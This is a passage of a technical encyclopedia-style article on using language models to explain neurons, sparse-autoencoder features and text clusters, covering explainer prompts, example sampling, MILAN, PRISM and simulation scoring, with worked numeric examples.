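# Automated interpretation of neurons, features and data clusters with language models

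## Units, features, clusters and the task of describing them

Automated interpretation uses a language model to describe a pattern that nobody has described yet. The pattern may be in the texts that activate a component of another neural network, or in a group of texts that an algorithm has sorted together, such as conversations between people and a chatbot. In both cases, the language model reads a sample of the texts and writes a short description of what they share. Researchers use these descriptions to study how neural networks work and what people do with AI.

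### Neurons and polysemanticity

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token has its own vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and each layer adds another vector to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The neurons are in one part of each layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). In the simplest design, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the incoming vector and passes it through a nonlinear function. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation on that token. "Activation" can also mean the whole vector of these numbers at one layer. A unit is anything inside a network whose activation one can record and describe, and a neuron is the obvious example.

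To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher can run a large body of text through the model and read the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, called its top-activating examples. These sometimes share an obvious theme, but often they do not. One neuron in the image network Inception v1, for example, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. So many neurons appeared to be polysemantic that researchers at Anthropic (2023) stopped treating the neuron as the unit to interpret.

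The leading explanation for polysemanticity has been superposition. A space with D dimensions has room for only D directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore give every concept its own direction and represent more concepts than it has neurons, though concepts that occur together would interfere somewhat. Each neuron would then play a part in many concepts. But superposition is only one possible cause of the polysemanticity that researchers observe. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists others. For example, even without superposition, two concepts may have directions at right angles to each other but at an angle to the neurons, so that each neuron responds to both.

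### Sparse autoencoders and features

If concepts are directions, one can try to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the residual stream of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The first half of their SAE, the encoder, turns the activation vector **x** into one number per feature:

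$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

The SAE learns the weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the bias $b_i$ for feature *i*. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The second half, the decoder, builds an approximation of the original vector from those numbers:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

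The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, which is what the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimizes the following quantity, averaged over many tokens:

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes activity, and λ sets the balance between them. For example, suppose the dictionary directions are the unit vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation vector is (1.2, 1.6). The SAE could rebuild the vector exactly from the first two directions, with activations of 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with an activation of 2. The penalty is 2.8λ with two features and 2λ with one, so training favours the single feature.

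Newer designs enforce sparsity more directly. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is a release of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 3 models. These SAEs set a feature to zero unless it passes a learned threshold, and their penalty depends on the number of active features, regardless of how strong they are.

In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Descriptions of the features can't account for the remaining variance, which could be as much as 35%, because it belongs to no feature. Templeton and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons and then predict their activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features than for the neurons.

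### Embeddings and clusters

Collections of text need a different starting point, since there is no neuron to record. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, its embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. An algorithm can then look for groups. A common choice is k-means, which divides the vectors into *k* clusters and tries to make this sum small:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sum_{\mathbf{e} \in C_j} \|\mathbf{e} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_j\|^2$$

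Here $C_j$ is a cluster and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_j$ is the mean of the embeddings in it. The user picks *k*, the number of clusters. The algorithm places *k* starting centres, often at the embeddings of randomly chosen texts. It then assigns every embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats both steps until no text changes cluster.

Take five messages to a chatbot, with embeddings of only two numbers (real ones have hundreds or thousands):

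| Message | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Fix this Python error | (9, 1) |
| Why does my loop never end? | (8, 2) |
| Sort a list in Java | (8, 0) |
| A recipe for lentil soup | (1, 8) |
| How long do I boil eggs? | (2, 9) |

Suppose *k* is 2 and the centres start on the first two messages, which are both about programming. The Java message joins the first centre. The soup and egg messages join the second, because (8, 2) is slightly closer to them than (9, 1) is. The centres move to (8.5, 0.5) and roughly (3.7, 6.3). The message about the loop is now closer to the first centre, so it joins that cluster, and the centres settle at about (8.3, 1) and (1.5, 8.5). A reader can see that one of the resulting lists is about programming and the other about cooking, but k-means doesn't produce these labels, so someone has to write them.

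### One task in both cases

A feature selects the tokens on which its activation is high, much as a cluster selects the texts nearest its centre, and neither comes with a name. Unlike a text, which k-means puts in exactly one cluster, a token can activate a few hundred features. In both cases, the task is to take some data points that belong to the selection, and perhaps some that do not, and write a sentence that would let a reader predict which new points belong. For a unit, that sentence is called the explanation, and the language model that writes it is called the explainer.

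Templeton and colleagues worked through one case by hand. A feature in their smallest dictionary fired on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a short Python program. Both "typos" and "bugs in Python" would fit that example. But the feature also fired on the same misspelling in C and Scheme, and it did not fire when "rihgt" appeared in an English sentence. It did fire on division by zero, where nothing is misspelt. They settled on describing the feature as responding to a broad variety of errors in code. The descriptions they discarded had all fitted the first example. The basic difficulty of the task is that a plausible description is easy to produce, and only further examples can show that it is wrong.

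Unlike a cluster, a feature also affects the model's output. Its decoder direction lies in the model's activation space, so a researcher can shift the activations along it and see what the model writes. When Templeton and colleagues held the code-error feature at a high value while the model processed a correct program, the model produced an error message. When they held it at a strongly negative value on a faulty program, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the bug. A feature's description can therefore cover the texts that activate it and the effect it has, and a good description of one may be a poor description of the other.

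### Why people automate it

The main reason is the number of features. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 33,554,432. About 65% of them never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves nearly 12 million. One person spending five minutes on each would need close to 500 working years to describe them. Google DeepMind (2024) released more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million features in total, for two fairly small models. McDougall and colleagues followed with SAEs for every layer of five more models, and each SAE has between 16,000 and a million features.

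Usage studies have the same problem. The study that introduced Clio, Anthropic's system for summarizing conversations, covered a million of them, and the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M is about as large. That is too many for people to read, and there are good reasons for people not to read private conversations.

The first methods described units in image networks. In 2017 Network Dissection compared the image regions that activated a unit with regions that people had labelled from a fixed list of concepts, and gave the unit the label that matched best. By 2022 researchers had a model that wrote free-form descriptions of vision neurons. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2, and Anthropic applied a similar method to SAE features. Dictionaries with millions of features followed in 2024, as did Clio, which applied the approach to conversations.

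### The dispute over neurons and features

Since 2023 much of this work has assumed that features make better units than neurons. Anthropic's interpretability team built its long-term agenda around breaking models into interpretable components, though Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has moved towards nearer-term safety work over the past year. In late 2026 several researchers challenged the assumption that features are better units.

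In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of that evidence in 2019. The last layer of Inception v1 had seemed almost entirely uninterpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In smaller versions of the network, neurons covered coarser concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones.

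In preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The 2023 project on GPT-2, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

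Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". The definition of "one thing" matters a great deal. One neuron in the essay began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself" as well. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and regards it as a natural extension of one function. That may be right as an account of how the neuron developed, but a reader who has to predict where it will fire still needs a description that mentions both "diy" and "do it yourself".

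The November challenge came from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as the texts that activate them. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, as they explain in Part 2. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by these texts, but its effect is to add "John" both times. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

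Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's because it concerns single occasions, whereas an explainer that works from activating texts has to cover everything that activates the neuron.

Earlier research on circuits, the small sets of units that are enough to produce a given behaviour, had supported the use of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many units Llama 3.1 8B needs to match verbs to their subjects when every other unit is fixed at its average activation. About 200 neurons gave near-perfect results, which made neurons comparable to SAE features. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP, where the neurons have already been mixed together, and that choice alone makes the circuits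 about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues also point to defects in learned dictionaries. An SAE fails to reconstruct part of the activation, one concept may split across several features, and a specific feature may absorb cases that a more general one should cover.

The sharpest exchange has been over sparsity. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those sub-networks, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. A pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest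 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear description, a full account of a single token in the largest model would therefore require hundreds of thousands of descriptions.

In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire's results were based on and proposed harder ones, including jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model must pick up from the prompt itself. The request seems fair, since safety researchers mostly want explanations for unusual behaviour. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

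Some of the disagreement may come from looking at different parts of the network. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, where individual coordinates have no particular meaning, so some other set of directions is needed. The case for neurons concerns the MLP. Linsefors (*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which needs compression much more, but none in the MLP neurons, where interference would do too much damage. If that is correct, both kinds of unit deserve descriptions. The 2024 comparison in which features scored higher than neurons does not rule this out, because it measured how well an explanation predicted each unit's activations. A neuron like the one for "John" could easily score poorly on that test while having one simple effect on the output.

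## How a language model writes an explanation from examples

Most explainers work only from the texts that activate a unit. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) established this approach in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where they had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI said at the time that the vast majority of these explanations scored poorly when used to predict the neurons' activations, and a member of the team noticed that the explanations were overly broad. Later researchers have kept the basic procedure and mostly changed which passages the explainer receives and how the prompt presents them.

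### From activations to a sentence

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely applicable open-source version for SAE features. They first ran ten million tokens of web text through the model in batches of 256 tokens and recorded each feature's activations. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 SAE features per layer, an average of 15% of features never fired on this text, so there were no examples from which to explain them. This was partly because the batches were short, as only 5% never fired with batches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE.

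For each remaining feature, the explainer receives a prompt containing 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature was active, with the active tokens marked. The instructions are to describe concisely what the passages have in common, ignore uninformative passages, and not list possible interpretations. The prompt also includes a few solved examples. In one, the marked words are idioms such as "over the moon", and the sample explanation is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." The explainer, usually Llama 3.1 70B, puts its explanation on the last line of its response so that a program can find it.

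### Two ways to lay out the evidence

Take an invented feature that fires on words for calling off a plan, and the passage "Our flight was cancelled again". Bills and colleagues would have given GPT-4 a list with one token per line, each followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10:

```
Our         0
flight      1
was         0
cancelled   10
again       0
```

Paulo and colleagues would keep the sentence whole and put the strength after it:

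```
Our flight was <<cancelled>> again
("cancelled", 10)
```

The list gives the strength of each activation, up to rounding, but it breaks up the sentence and takes about four times as many tokens as the text alone. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) compared the list with several simpler formats on GPT-2 XL neurons. The average prompt took 2,338 tokens with the list, 886 with brackets around the active tokens, and 959 with the plain text followed by a summary of the most active tokens.

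With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average simulation score (the correlation between a neuron's true activations and those a second model predicts from the explanation) was 0.17 for the list, 0.19 for the brackets and 0.21 for the summary. With GPT-4, all the formats scored about 0.17, with no significant difference. Five of the researchers also rated explanations without knowing which format had produced them. They rated the summary format clearly higher than the list with GPT-3.5, but not with GPT-4. The simpler formats therefore helped GPT-3.5, but their main advantage with GPT-4 was lower cost.

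It is less clear whether the explainer needs the activation values. When Lee and colleagues added them to a format that already had brackets and a summary, GPT-3.5's explanations scored slightly lower. Paulo and colleagues found that including them raised the scores of Llama 3.1 70B's explanations by about 0.01.

Both layouts are still in use. Neuronpedia, a public site with a page for each feature, has labels that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the list format. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adapts the list to a vision model by pairing each activation with a caption of an image patch. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses marked passages with two kinds of bracket, one for the token with the highest activation and one for any stretch that reaches at least 60% of that activation. The brackets keep some information about activation strength without numbers.

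### Which passages the explainer receives

Bills and colleagues searched 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens and gave GPT-4 the five that contained a neuron's highest activations. This is the cheapest choice, and it can mislead. Suppose the invented feature has these activations:

| Activation | Passage |
|---|---|
| 9.6 | Our flight was <<cancelled>> an hour before boarding |
| 9.1 | The airline <<cancelled>> every departure to Oslo |
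| 8.8 | Refunds for <<cancelled>> flights take a week |
| 5.3 | The match was <<called off>> because of snow |
| 4.6 | The council <<scrapped>> its plans for a tram |
| 2.2 | She <<withdrew>> her offer on the house |
| 1.7 | The wedding is <<off>> |
| 0 | The flight landed in Oslo on time |
| 0 | The match ended in a draw |

An explainer given only the top three passages would reasonably write "cancelled flights". That explanation misses four of the seven activating passages in the table, but a test on strongly activating passages would not reveal the mistake, because the explanation fits those passages well. An explainer given some passages from each level of activation could write "words for calling off something planned", which covers all seven.

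With only the first four rows, an explainer might settle on "disruption to travel and sport" or "flights and matches". The two silent passages rule out "flights and matches", because they mention a flight and a match and the feature does not fire on them. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) builds this reasoning into the prompt, which tells the explainer to list the topics that the activating texts share and then remove any that also appear in the silent ones. The prompt in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) likewise requires concrete attributes that are present in the first set of texts and absent from the second.

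Contrasting passages are useful only if they are similar enough to the activating ones. Most features fire on less than 0.1% of text, so a random passage that doesn't activate the feature is probably unrelated to its topic and would rule out almost no explanations. Harder cases can come from text that activates a feature with a similar decoder direction but not the feature being explained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses such passages to test explanations. To write the explanations, it gives the explainer up to ten top-activating examples plus five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations, all from articles kept separate from the test articles.

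### What changes the quality of an explanation

Paulo and colleagues varied one choice at a time on a set of about 500 features. They judged the results mainly by detection and fuzzing, two yes-or-no tests of whether an explanation fits a passage or the tokens marked in it. Guessing gives about 0.5. These are median scores:

| Choice | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
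| Random activating examples | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Examples from each activation level | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 10 examples | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 40 examples | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 60 examples | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as explainer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B as explainer | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as explainer | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A person as explainer | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Neither the length of the passages nor asking the explainer to reason step by step first made a significant difference. Wider sampling raised scores by only a few hundredths, while the scores of the middle half of features spanned about two tenths.

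The average gain is small, but the scores for some features rose or fell sharply. One feature fired on text about buffers. From its top examples, the explainer described a buffer as something that separates or protects, and the explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. A sample from the whole range of activations showed that the feature also fired on "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. Another feature's top examples were plainly about food, often leftovers, and the explanation scored 0.89 on both tests. With the wider sample, the explainer missed the food theme and wrote about prepositions, articles and words for possession, and the scores fell to 0.57 and 0.54, barely better than guessing.

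The design of the test also favours wide sampling. Paulo and colleagues drew the activating test passages evenly from ten levels of activation, so an explanation based on the same spread had an advantage. They point out that the benefit would disappear if the test used only the strongest activations. On a third test, which compares embeddings of the explanation and the passages, explanations based on the top examples scored slightly higher. Wide sampling therefore seems right for finding everything that activates a feature, but the top examples may work better for someone who only cares about strong activations.

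The results for different explainers suggest that a stronger model would not have helped much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than Llama 3.1 70B, and both matched a person who wrote explanations for 100 features, except on simulation, where the person scored 0.36 and the models about 0.30. This gap suggests that the models' explanations were less exact about which tokens matter. However, these are 2024 models, and Paulo and colleagues had tuned their prompt for Llama.

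Some explanations fail because of the unit being explained. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people sort failures by their source, with the help of explanations from three different explainers. An explainer can miss a surface pattern, such as a shared suffix, or miss the context, such as a shared topic or tone. But the SAE may have learned a feature with no coherent pattern, or split one concept arbitrarily between two features. A better explainer could fix only the first two problems.

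Writing explanations has become cheap. Lee and colleagues paid about $200 per 1,000 neurons for GPT-4 to write explanations in all five of their formats, or roughly 4 cents per explanation. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of their method at $200 per million features, or 0.02 cents each. EleutherAI, the research group where most of them worked, had earlier estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is about 0.1 or 0.6 cents per feature. It put the cost of previous methods at about $200,000, or 13 cents per feature.

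### MILAN's rule for specific wording

Explainers often produce descriptions that are true but too general. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, had tackled this problem for vision neurons a year before Bills and colleagues turned to GPT-2. Their method, MILAN, represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. Call this evidence *E*. MILAN looks for the description *d* with the highest value of

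$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first term rewards a description that a person would be likely to give for these image regions, and the second penalizes one that a person would be likely to give for any neuron. Hernandez and colleagues estimated both probabilities with models trained on 60,000 human-written descriptions of about 20,000 units.

One of their neurons fires on grass near animals, but not on grass alone. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the two probabilities are as follows, with λ at 0.2, the value they used:

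| Description | Probability given the images | Probability for any neuron | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| grass | 0.10 | 0.05 | −1.70 |
| grass near animals | 0.05 | 0.0001 | −1.15 |

Given the images, "grass" is twice as likely a description as "grass near animals", so an ordinary captioning model would output "grass". MILAN outputs "grass near animals" because people rarely describe other neurons that way.

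When λ is 1, the formula equals $\log p(E \mid d) - \log p(E)$ by Bayes' rule. The last term is the same for every description, so the best description is the one that makes the evidence most probable. "Grass" fits many different images, so any particular set of 15 is improbable given that description. A narrower description that still fits those 15 makes them more probable. In practice, the full penalty also discourages common words such as "the" and makes the output ungrammatical, so Hernandez and colleagues reduced it. They also used the formula to choose only among 50 candidates that were already probable given the images.

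On four networks that MILAN had not trained on, the rule brought its descriptions closer to human ones than captioning did, though the gain on a text-similarity score was only 0.01 to 0.08. MILAN still made mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes. According to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), more recent systems show the top images to a general-purpose model, sometimes with the inactive regions hidden or a heatmap on top. These prompts don't explicitly penalize generic wording. Including contrasting examples, which don't activate the unit, can also discourage generic descriptions, because such descriptions would fit those examples too.

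### When the corpus changes the meaning

No choice of passages can reveal a pattern that is missing from the corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found an example in BERT, an early language model from Google. They represented each sentence by a vector of 768 numbers from the last layer and treated each number as a neuron. These numbers are coordinates of the model's running total, not MLP neurons. They read the ten sentences that gave a neuron its highest values.

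The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each of three datasets, and any one of these patterns alone would have supported a confident explanation. In the Quora dataset, the sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and reported events. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase.

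Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in lists of sentences without knowing which lists came from neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and 14% of the lists of random sentences, but also in 82% of the lists for random directions in the vector space. Across four corpora, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

The main cause appears to be geometric. Each corpus occupies its own region of the space, and within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest along almost any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with something in common, whether or not the direction means anything. The annotators also varied a lot in how readily they found patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

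The study covered only 25 neurons in one small model and evaluated whole sentences, so the exact rates may not apply to SAE features. But I think the warning applies to any explainer that reads a list of top examples, because a coherent list is weak evidence that the unit is coherent.

 

Paulo and colleagues found that features were about equally easy to explain on two different corpora. But both corpora were broad mixtures of text, and similar average scores do not show that an explanation written from one would hold on the other. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that pipeline choices of this kind account for most of the variance in scores.

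A model can also generate the examples. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to write text that activates a given direction as strongly as possible. A batch of eight such texts activated the target SAE feature 89% of the time, and for 30% of features it produced a stronger activation than any example in the corpus. But stronger examples are not necessarily more informative. An explainer described features worse when it worked from these texts than when it worked from corpus passages, possibly because the generated texts were less varied.

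### Several descriptions for one unit

A single sentence describes a polysemantic unit poorly. MILAN's description of a neuron that responded to dog faces and cupcakes, for instance, left out the cupcakes. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, converts them to embeddings and divides them into five clusters with k-means. A language model then describes each cluster from its 20 most activating excerpts. The unit probably has one meaning if the five descriptions are nearly the same, and is probably polysemantic if they differ widely. Earlier work had labelled one GPT-2 XL neuron "possibly monosemantic", but PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

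To test a description, Kopf and colleagues generated texts that fit it and measured how often these activated the unit more than control texts did, with 0.5 being chance. On GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, against 0.64 for the single descriptions from Bills and colleagues' method. PRISM has an advantage in this comparison because it gets five attempts. When Kopf and colleagues shuffled the descriptions among neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The higher score with the correct neurons is good evidence that PRISM's descriptions capture something real about them, but the average PRISM description also scored only 0.65, so many of the five are weak. On SAE features from Gemma Scope, even the best of five scored 0.54, slightly below the 0.58 of a rival method that also uses a feature's effect on the output.

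*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) works in the opposite order. Its explainer first writes one broad explanation that keeps every plausible cue. A second model splits this explanation into simple conditions, and a clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings. This avoids fixing the number of descriptions in advance, but anything the first explanation leaves out is lost. Liu and colleagues found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

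These counts are hard to reconcile with Cammarata's estimate that most neuron poles in a larger Qwen model have one main job. Both the models and the counting rules differ. A clustering algorithm may separate a spelling pattern from a phrase with the same meaning, while Cammarata would count both as one job.

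## Scoring an explanation by predicting activations

A correct explanation should let a reader who has never seen the unit's activations predict them. Nearly all automatic scoring methods build on this idea. A second language model, the scorer, receives the explanation and some passages that the explainer did not see, and predicts where the unit is active. A program then compares the predictions with the true activations. The methods differ in what the scorer predicts and which passages it receives, and the choice of passages often matters more.

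### Simulation scoring

Bills and colleagues scored their explanations of GPT-2 neurons by simulation. The scorer reads the explanation and a passage, and predicts how strongly each token activates the neuron on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_i$ and the predictions $s_i$ over all the tokens in the test:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})(s_i-\bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}}$$

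Here $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the averages of $a$ and $s$. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and a score of 0 means they are no better than chance.

Take the invented feature from the previous section, which fires on words for calling off a plan. Suppose the explainer has settled on the narrower explanation "cancelled flights", and the scorer makes these predictions:

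| Token | Oslo | flights | cancelled | or | scrapped | today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The averages are 2.33 and 2. The numerator is 50, and the sums of squares in the denominator are 67.3 and 62, so r is 50/√(67.3 × 62), or about 0.77. With the better explanation, "words for calling off something planned", the scorer might predict 9 for "cancelled", 6 for "scrapped" and 0 for the rest, which would give a score above 0.99. But 0.77 is still high for an explanation that missed one of the two active words, because the large correct prediction for "cancelled" made up for most of the error on "scrapped".

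### What GPT-4 achieved on GPT-2

Bills and colleagues also used GPT-4 as the scorer. They tested each neuron on ten excerpts, five with its highest activations and five chosen at random, according to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023). They included the top excerpts because most neurons rarely fire, so a small random sample might contain hardly any activations to predict.

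The average score was about 0.15. Roughly 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI described most of these neurons as not very interesting. The method worked less well in later layers and on larger models. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

A low score can have several causes. The explanation may be wrong, the scorer may apply a good explanation badly, or the neuron may have no short description. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes an experiment by Bills and colleagues that points to the third cause. The team searched one layer for directions that GPT-4 could explain. They started from a random direction and had GPT-4 explain it and predict its activations. They then adjusted the direction so that its activations matched the predictions better, and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored 0.72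 on average, compared with 0.15 for the neurons in that layer. Some of this gain is automatic because the search optimized the score itself, but the result still shows that GPT-4 could write and apply accurate explanations when a unit had a short description.

Bills and colleagues also checked the correlation score against two other standards. They replaced a neuron's activations inside GPT-2 with the predicted ones and measured how much the output changed. The correlation score was a reasonable substitute for this test, which takes more compute. They also confirmed that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. This mattered because, when the explainer and scorer are built on the same model, an explanation might score well through wording that means little to people.

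### Training models on the score

Researchers can use a reliable score to choose between explanations and to train a better explainer. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research organization Transluce did both in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activations.

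An explainer wrote many candidate descriptions of each neuron, each from a different selection of 10 to 20 top-activating examples. A scorer then tested every candidate on 25 new passages, 20 top-activating and 5 random. The highest-scoring candidate was kept. For one neuron, the candidate "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while another that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

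The original form of simulation was too slow for this many candidates. It needs a large model and a long prompt, and it computes each prediction by averaging the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the scorer assigns to each. Choi and colleagues instead trained Llama 3.1 8B to read a description and a passage and output the activations directly. They trained a first version on true activations from about 2,000 neurons, paired with randomly chosen candidate descriptions. They then used that version to find the best candidates for another 2,000 neurons and trained a second version on those, so that it learned from more accurate descriptions.

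Choi and colleagues also used the scores to train the explainer. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 candidate explanations for each of 2,000 neurons, and the explainer learned to produce the highest-scoring one directly from the examples. With 50 attempts, the trained explainer reached a score that the untrained one would have needed about 150 attempts to reach. For the final database, they kept the best of 25 attempts per neuron. Writing the explanations cost about $16,000 and scoring them cost $5,000, for a total of 4.6 cents per neuron.

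Choi and colleagues compared the automated descriptions with ones that an expert, one of their own team, wrote by hand for 100 neurons. The expert spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron and could revise a description after seeing its score. The automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. The scorer gave the automated descriptions an advantage, because it had been trained on the output of a similar explainer. With an ordinary prompted Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, the automated descriptions still scored higher, but by a smaller margin, averaging 0.38 to the expert's 0.34.

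The drop from 0.61 to 0.38 came entirely from changing the scorer, since the descriptions and neurons were the same. A simulation score therefore means little without knowing which model made the predictions. The gap between 0.15 for GPT-2 and 0.61 for Llama doesn't show a fourfold improvement in explanations, because the two studies used different scorers and passages and explained different models.

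Choi and colleagues warn that a trained scorer may learn links between wording and activations that a person would not see, and then give high scores to descriptions that are less useful to people. They tested mostly on top-activating passages, so their scores are also limited evidence about weaker activations. While using the descriptions, they found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

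### Detection, fuzzing and two cheaper scores

A typical SAE feature is inactive on almost every token, so a scorer that simulates it mostly predicts zeros. Paulo and colleagues argue that whether such a feature is on or off captures most of its behaviour. They treat the explanation as a classifier that should separate passages that activate the feature from those that do not, and propose four ways to test this. They also propose an intervention score, which concerns the feature's effect on the output.

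In **detection**, the scorer reads the explanation and several passages, then says whether the feature fires anywhere in each passage. In **fuzzing**, some tokens in each passage are marked. These may be the tokens that activated the feature or different ones, and the scorer judges whether the marks are correct.

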